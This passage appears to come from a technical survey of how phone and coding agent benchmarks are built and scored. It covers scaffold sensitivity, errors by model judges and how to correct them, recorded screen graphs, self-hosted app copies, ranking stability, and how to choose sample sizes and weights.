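Training may be one reason a model suits some scaffolds better than others. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran open models in four coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. The first four models in the table had extra training for software work, and three of them started from the last model listed.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
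|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (no extra training) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |

Among the four trained models, SERA came first in OpenHands and last in Claude Code. It led Nex-N1 by 3.7 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 17.4 in Claude Code. That 21.1-point change is nearly five standard errors, although the OpenHands scores come from the models' developers and the Claude Code scores from the researchers' own runs.

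Some of the failures came from formatting. SWE-Lego was trained on recordings made in OpenHands, and OpenCode could not parse SWE-Lego's commands, so most of its runs in OpenCode contained no usable action. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models also learn a scaffold's planning patterns, such as when to stop exploring and start editing.

They argue that training causes the sensitivity, because untrained models' scores vary by fewer points. But the untrained Qwen3-32B lost a larger share of its successes between its best scaffold and its worst (72%) than SERA did (51%). Training cannot be the whole explanation if the untrained model was already that sensitive.

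### Rankings that survived a change of scaffold

Bulut and Starace both cite Ndzomga's finding, described earlier, that rankings held up under a change of scaffold when scores did not. Ndzomga did not test whether models keep their order from one scaffold to another, though the finding could easily be read that way.

The predicted and actual rankings both come from the same agents in the same left-out scaffold. The test therefore shows that a selection of tasks remains useful for ranking agents in a new scaffold, but it does not compare how models rank across scaffolds.

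On Online-Mind2Web, Ndzomga used only the tasks of medium difficulty, about 95 of 300, to predict the agents' order in a left-out scaffold, with a correlation of 0.91. Hardy and colleagues estimated an agreement between scaffolds of only 0.151 on the same benchmark. Both results can be right, because a short test can reproduce a full benchmark's ranking of agents even if that ranking poorly predicts which model would win in another scaffold.

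### How far this applies to phones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding, web and general-purpose agents. SPA-Bench tests phone agents, but its seven strongest all use the same model, so their results cannot show whether the scaffolds would rank in the same order with another model. The seven agents' success rates on single-app tasks span about 29 points, close to the spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across its nine coding scaffolds.

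A scaffold's effect may depend more on the model in phone agents than in coding agents. Coding agents mostly read and write text, whereas a phone agent's scaffold also determines whether the model sees a screenshot, a list of on-screen elements or both. In D-GARA, for example, removing the list reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance far more than AgentCPM-GUI's.

If the model did matter as much on phones as Bulut found for coding, Chen and colleagues' counting rule would be hard to defend, because it would merge the agents that differ most while counting the most similar ones separately.

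## Building broader tests, and the errors they bring

When researchers add commercial apps, ads or other languages to a benchmark, they give up some control over the test. They may not be able to read an app's data to check a result, or reset the app between runs. Research teams have dealt with this by using a model to judge runs in live apps, running their own copies of apps, recording enough screens to imitate an app, or adding interruptions to apps they control. Each approach introduces errors, some of which can be mistaken for differences between agents or languages.

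### A model as the judge

SPA-Bench uses live commercial apps, so Chen and colleagues could not look up most results in a database. For tasks within one app, they check success in two stages. People list key components for each task, meaning text that should appear on the screen if the agent succeeds. In the first stage, software searches the run's screenshots for this text and fails the run if any of it is missing. In the second, a vision-language model looks at each remaining run and decides whether the agent completed the task.

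The first stage takes little compute and avoids model calls on obvious failures. The second catches runs in which the right words appear but the task was not completed. In the Deliveroo task, for example, "McDonald's" and "fries" both appear on the restaurant's menu even if the basket is empty.

Tasks that span several apps need a different check, because the evidence is spread over more screens. Chen and colleagues divide such a task into one subtask per app, split the agent's run the same way, and have the model judge each part. If the model judged each of two parts correctly 95% of the time, it would get both right about 90% of the time.

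They compared the verdicts with those of human graders using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Precision is the share of runs the judge passed that the graders also passed. Recall is the share of runs the graders passed that the judge also passed. Neither can be lower than F1/(2 − F1), the value it takes when the other is perfect.

| Tasks | F1 | Lowest possible precision or recall |
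|---|---|---|
| English, one app | 0.926 | 0.862 |
| Chinese, one app | 0.884 | 0.792 |
| Several apps | 0.845 | 0.732 |

A judge with an F1 of 0.884 could therefore miss a fifth of the successes, making agents look worse than they are, or pass many failures, making them look better.

Judging errors also affect the comparison between languages. The seven GPT-4o agents in SPA-Bench averaged 43% in English and 32% in Chinese. If judges with exactly these F1 values had produced those averages, the true average could be anywhere from 37% to 50% in English and from 25% to 40% in Chinese. The ranges overlap, so F1 alone cannot rule out that judging errors created the whole gap. That would be an odd coincidence, though, because the judges would have to err mostly by passing failed attempts in English and almost entirely by rejecting successful ones in Chinese.

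### How a judge can create a difference

Let p be the agent's true success rate. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and let c be its specificity, the share of failed runs that it correctly fails. Then:

observed rate = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Suppose an agent completes 45% of tasks in both English and Chinese, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 in both. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 in English but 0.85 in Chinese, the observed completion rates are 45.5% and 41.0%. The agent appears to do 4.5 points worse in Chinese only because the judge misses more of its successes there.

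The same error can give two equally good agents different scores. One agent might stop on the page that confirms an order, while the other returns to the home screen. A judge that relies heavily on the last screenshot would miss more of the second agent's successes. Adding tasks would not fix this, because the average error would stay the same.

Researchers can correct for it by having people grade a sample of runs in each condition, estimating s and c, and solving for p:

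p = (observed rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

With the Chinese figures, this gives (0.41 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 45%. But the correction's accuracy depends on the sample used to estimate the judge's error rates. If people graded 60 successful runs, the sensitivity estimate of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, which adds about 2.6 points of uncertainty to the corrected score. The sample also has to cover each agent separately if the judge's error rates differ between agents.

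### Copies that researchers run themselves

MobileWorld needs no judge because Kong and colleagues run the servers of its open-source apps themselves. They fill the apps and an emulated phone with contacts, messages and emails, then save a snapshot of the phone. Every run starts from a saved snapshot.

Because Kong and colleagues control the servers and the phone, they can check the results directly. In 95 of the 201 tasks, the benchmark checks a server's database for the expected change, and in 74 it inspects files on the phone. In another 22, the agent has to provide information, and the benchmark compares its answer with the correct text. For the remaining ten, they modified the app to record what the agent did, such as the address and text of an email.

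Fixed checks always give the same verdict on the same evidence, but they can still be wrong. A text match may reject a correct answer in unexpected wording. A database check whose designer did not anticipate extra messages would pass an agent that sent the right message but also sent it to the wrong person. Results can also vary by chance in the 45 tasks where the agent has to ask for missing information, because a language model plays the user.

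Most of the work is in preparation, because each app needs a working server, believable content and a check for every task. Once these exist, later runs take no more human work than the first.

The method can cover only apps with a usable open-source counterpart. Mattermost has channels and direct messages like Slack's, but an agent that can use one may still struggle with the other. A copy also has only the ads, recommendations and login checks that researchers put into it. Testing on a copy can show whether an agent handles a kind of app, such as a shop or a workplace chat, but not how well the agent would do in the current commercial version.

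### Recorded graphs of screens

Recordings can cover almost any commercial app, but a single recording shows only one way of doing a task. *MobiBench* (2025) found an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step of a phone task. An agent that picked at random among three valid actions would match a recording on every step of a four-step task only about 1% of the time, even though all its actions were valid.

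A graph of screens allows more than one path. Each point is a screen, and each link is an action leading from one screen to another. Suppose one person reaches a shop's search page from the home screen and filters by price, while another reaches it through a menu and sorts by rating. After researchers merge the two copies of the search page, an agent can arrive through the menu and filter by price, although nobody recorded that combination.

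*MobiFlow* (2026) builds such graphs for 240 tasks in 20 widely used apps. People carry out each task on a real phone while a tool saves the screenshots, actions and on-screen elements. The researchers label the screens and merge those with the same label. Seven recordings covered all the valid paths for posting a comment on Weibo, which takes around 15 steps. The whole process, including a manual check, took less than ten minutes.

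The graphs stay small because they leave out everything irrelevant to the task. Across 30 popular apps, a screen had an average of 55.8 elements that an agent could use, but only 1.7 that mattered for a given task. Over five steps, 55.8 options per screen would produce about 540 million possible paths, while 1.7 would produce about 14 and *MobiBench*'s rate of 2.95 would produce about 220. The two projects counted different things in different apps, but the difference between their rates suggests that a graph could easily omit valid paths.

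If the graph omits a path, an agent that takes it is counted as making a mistake. In *MobiFlow*, a wrong action leaves the screen unchanged, leads to a blank screen or brings up a prompt. A real app would open the wrong product or a settings page, and the agent would have to notice and find its way back. The agent therefore gets an unusually clear sign that something went wrong, and the graph mostly doesn't test whether it can recover. *MobiFlow* adds a separate set of tasks with deliberate wrong turns to test recovery.

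*SMAN-Bench* starts from Mobile3M, a much larger graph of about 3.1 million screens that some of the same researchers had helped to build by letting software explore 49 apps. It works backwards from a path in the graph to an instruction, using models to infer what each action was for and then filling in a template. This yields more than 12,000 tasks at little cost per task, but some of them are unnatural. In a quality check, 8% of the more complex tasks were unsatisfactory.

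Searches are a particular problem because no recording can hold every result. *SMAN-Bench* treats any search outside its fixed pool of terms as invalid, even if the live app would have found the right item. Content that changes is easier to imitate. In *ColorBench* (2025), one point in the graph can hold several versions of a screen with different recommendations, as long as the same actions lead to the same places.

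Allowing several paths can change which agent looks better. *SMAN-Bench* scored AppAgent and MobileAgentV2 on both a single-path and a multi-path test. In the single-path test, the agent sees the recorded screens in order and has to match every action. In the multi-path test, it moves through the graph and has to reach a correct final page. The table shows success rates on the simpler tasks.

| Base model | AppAgent, single path | MobileAgentV2, single path | AppAgent, multiple paths | MobileAgentV2, multiple paths |
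|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.5% | 13.5% | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4v | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.1% | 13.0% | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 20.5% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 4.5% |
| InternVL2-40B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 3.5% |

With GPT-4o, AppAgent leads MobileAgentV2 by 5.0 points on single paths but trails it by 5.7 on multiple paths. The paper explains that the single-path test gives the agent a correct history at every step, while in the multi-path test the agent's own mistakes carry over. MobileAgentV2 reviews its actions, which helps it recover from mistakes. The order reverses only with the two GPT models, and AppAgent stays ahead with the other three, though the paper presents the reversal as a general result.

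Tests on recorded graphs are highly repeatable because the same action always leads to the same state. It is less clear whether they predict performance in live apps. *MobiFlow* claims that its results agree more closely with human assessments than AndroidWorld's do, but it gives no figures to support this.

### Adding interruptions to controlled apps

Researchers can also start with an app they already control and add the missing condition, as Wu and colleagues did in RealGUINoise by editing apps' source code. How much work this takes depends on the app. Drawing a dialog over it is quick, but changing how its buttons respond requires access to its code.

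Adding ads to recordings takes even less work. *SMAN-Bench* includes a version of AITZ, an older set of recorded phone tasks, with one ad inserted into each of 2,504 runs. The share of correct actions fell from 46.9% to 43.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 48.6% to 45.1% for OS-Atlas-7B. These overall averages largely obscure the effect of the ads, because each run has only one ad and several ordinary steps. At the steps with an ad, the two models chose correctly only 17.4% and 21.7% of the time.

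Inserted ads are also simpler than real ones. In the ad-heavy apps that *SMAN-Bench* uses for another set of tasks, some ads vanish after a countdown, so a slow agent may tap whatever was underneath. Some videos cannot be closed at first, and a mistaken tap can open a different app. A benchmark with only still images would not capture these behaviors.

### Diversity and stability

Widening a benchmark can make its overall ranking less stable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compared benchmarks to elections in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They measured diversity by how much model rankings differ between tasks, and stability by how well the overall ranking holds up under changes that should not affect it. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more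 diverse ones were less stable.

For benchmarks that combine rankings, one such change is adding models that nobody would choose. Suppose agent A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. With only these two agents, A's ranks add up to 4 and B's to 5, so A wins with the lower total. If two weaker agents are added and finish last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for a total of 6. B's ranks stay at 2, 2 and 1, so B now wins with a total of 5, although neither agent has changed.

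Most phone benchmarks average success rates, so weak newcomers cannot do this. But rescaling one task's scores can affect the averages, even if the agents stay in the same order on that task. A judge's errors rescale scores in this way because, by the formula above, they multiply every gap between agents by s + c − 1, which is 0.90 for the English judge in the example and 0.80 for the Chinese one.

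| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, English | 60% | 40% |
| True rate, Chinese | 30% | 51% |
| True average | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Observed rate, English | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Observed rate, Chinese | 29.0% | 45.8% |
| Observed average | 44.0% | 43.4% |

The judge ranks the agents correctly in each language, but its average puts the wrong agent first. If one agent had led in both languages, it would have kept its overall lead. A small scoring error can decide the winner when different agents lead in different conditions.

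The average is fragile because which agent is better depends on the language. A narrower benchmark would not be an improvement. An English-only test would give a stable answer, with A first by 20 points, but it would be useless to someone who works in Chinese.

Not every added condition brings diversity in Zhang and Hardt's sense. LoWAgent's eight models rank in the same order in English and Hindi, so adding Hindi tasks would hardly change the overall ranking, whereas adding interruptions would change it a great deal.

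Hardy and colleagues project that spreading tasks over more benchmarks makes a general ranking more reliable. They ask whether a ranking would hold for other tasks, while Zhang and Hardt ask whether it would survive trivial changes to the same tasks. A benchmark can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the projection does not contradict Zhang and Hardt.

### Live apps that change

Live apps change between tests, a problem that recordings and self-hosted copies largely avoid. *SMAN-Bench* lists system updates, app updates and stored user preferences among the reasons that live results fluctuate. If one agent is tested in March and another in September, a redesigned menu may account for the difference between their scores.

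For this reason, *MobiAgent* (2025), which introduced an earlier benchmark also called MobiFlow, treats absolute scores mainly as a reference and considers relative scores more accurate. This is sensible if all the agents run during the same period. It is less safe if an update affects them unequally, for example by removing text labels that one agent reads and another ignores. The researchers also picked tasks that worked in the apps at the time. This avoids blaming agents for broken tasks, but a later test that drops different tasks is no longer the same test.

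Researchers can help detect such changes by running the same reference agent, with the same model and scaffold, in every round of testing. A large fall in its score probably means that the apps have become harder. A fall from 50% to 44% on 150 tasks could easily be chance, since it is only about one standard error if the two runs are independent. One reference agent also cannot show whether an update hurt agents of another kind, so it is safer to use at least two, one working from screenshots and one from the accessibility tree. Both should run on models with downloadable weights, since a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts.

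Resetting the phone does not reset a commercial app's servers, so someone may also have to empty the basket, clear the search history and log in again between runs. Testing eleven agents on SPA-Bench's 340 tasks takes 3,740 runs. If each run needed two minutes of manual work, the total would be about 125 hours, or 375 with three runs per task. Where a full reset is impossible, researchers can at least vary the order of the agents so that the same one doesn't always go first.

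### Too few tasks in each condition

Adding conditions to a benchmark with a fixed number of tasks leaves fewer tasks for each condition. Suppose researchers divided 340 tasks evenly among two languages, two types of app, and screens with and without ads. Each of the eight combinations would have about 42 tasks, and a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of nearly eight points. The change in the gap between two agents from one combination to another would have a standard error of about 15 points, so only very large changes would stand out from chance.

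Two of the benchmarks described above already have this problem. The ad-heavy part of *SMAN-Bench* has 100 tasks, and 14 of the 18 combinations of model and scaffold completed three or fewer. Their scores show that the tasks were hard but give almost no evidence of which agent handles ads better. *MobiFlow* divides 80 tasks among four special scenarios, about 20 for each.

*MobiFlow*'s results also show why the tasks should match. *MobiFlow* compared how close ten models got to the goal, first on basic tasks and then on tasks with ads, pop-ups and other interference. GPT-5 dropped from fourth place to seventh, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from fifth to second. But the tasks with interference were a separate set, so the change of order could come from the interference or from the choice of tasks. Claude's score rose from 60.3% to 70.1%, and pop-ups are unlikely to have helped, so the second set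 was probably easier for it in some other way.

With paired tasks, each agent attempts the same task with and without the added condition. This removes differences between the two sets of tasks and makes the results more precise. Suppose an agent completes 75 of 150 tasks without ads and 60 with them, a drop of ten points. If the two sets of tasks were unrelated, the standard error of the drop would be 5.7 points. If they were the same tasks, and the agent lost 20 of its successes and gained five new ones, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Pairing would make the same drop fairly convincing instead of suggestive, without any extra runs. *Trace2World*'s 100 matched tasks in real and copied apps show that pairing is possible even with commercial apps.

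Some of the losses and gains in a paired test come from the agent's inconsistency, and repeated runs reduce this noise. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of 150 tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. If ads had no effect, the difference between a single run with ads and one without would still have a standard error of 3.5 points. Three runs of each would reduce it to 2.0 points. Repeated runs help less with a single overall score, where the standard error would fall only from 4.1 to 3.6 points, because most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

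Some agents need more repeated runs than others. *MobiFlow* tested two general-purpose models and two specially trained ones several times on the same tasks. The general-purpose models' results varied much more, while the specially trained models tended to take the same path each time. A single run may therefore give a fairly good picture of a specially trained model's performance but a poor one of a general-purpose model's.

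Researchers can also save tasks by changing one condition at a time. Three conditions with two settings each make eight combinations, but a basic version and three variations make only four, which leaves 85 tasks for each. However, this misses effects that appear only when conditions are combined. For example, GPT-6 Luna handled interruptions much better in Bengali than in English on LoWAgent's government portal.

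### Results by condition, with stated weights

Many of these problems become less serious if researchers publish a success rate for each condition as well as the average. Readers can then see, for example, that two agents swap ranks when ads are present, or that a score in one language is based on 20 tasks. Publishing the judge's accuracy for each condition would also let readers correct the success rates themselves.

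An overall score still requires weights, and weights based on how people use their phones would be easier to defend than the mix of tasks that researchers happened to write. A phone company could record what share of its users' requests involve each language and type of app, and how often a pop-up appears, then publish these figures next to the score.

Download counts are easy to find and are a reasonable guide to which apps a benchmark should include, but they are a poor guide to how much each app should count. *SMAN-Bench* uses them to choose its apps, taking at least the top three in each category. In music, QQ Music and Kugou account for 78% of monthly downloads among the apps it counts. But people may download an app once and open it every day, and they may never want an agent to operate it.

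When nobody knows the right weights, researchers can report the weight at which two agents swap ranks. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna, that weight is 5% for interruptions, so almost any realistic amount of interruption favours GPT-6 Luna. If the weight is near 50%, readers need to know their own habits before they can choose.

Weights also affect how many tasks each condition needs. Suppose a benchmark has 150 tasks without interruptions and 20 with them, and each group counts for half the score. The overall score would have a standard error of about 5.9 points, nearly all of it from the 20 interrupted tasks. Splitting the same 170 tasks evenly would reduce it to 3.8 points.
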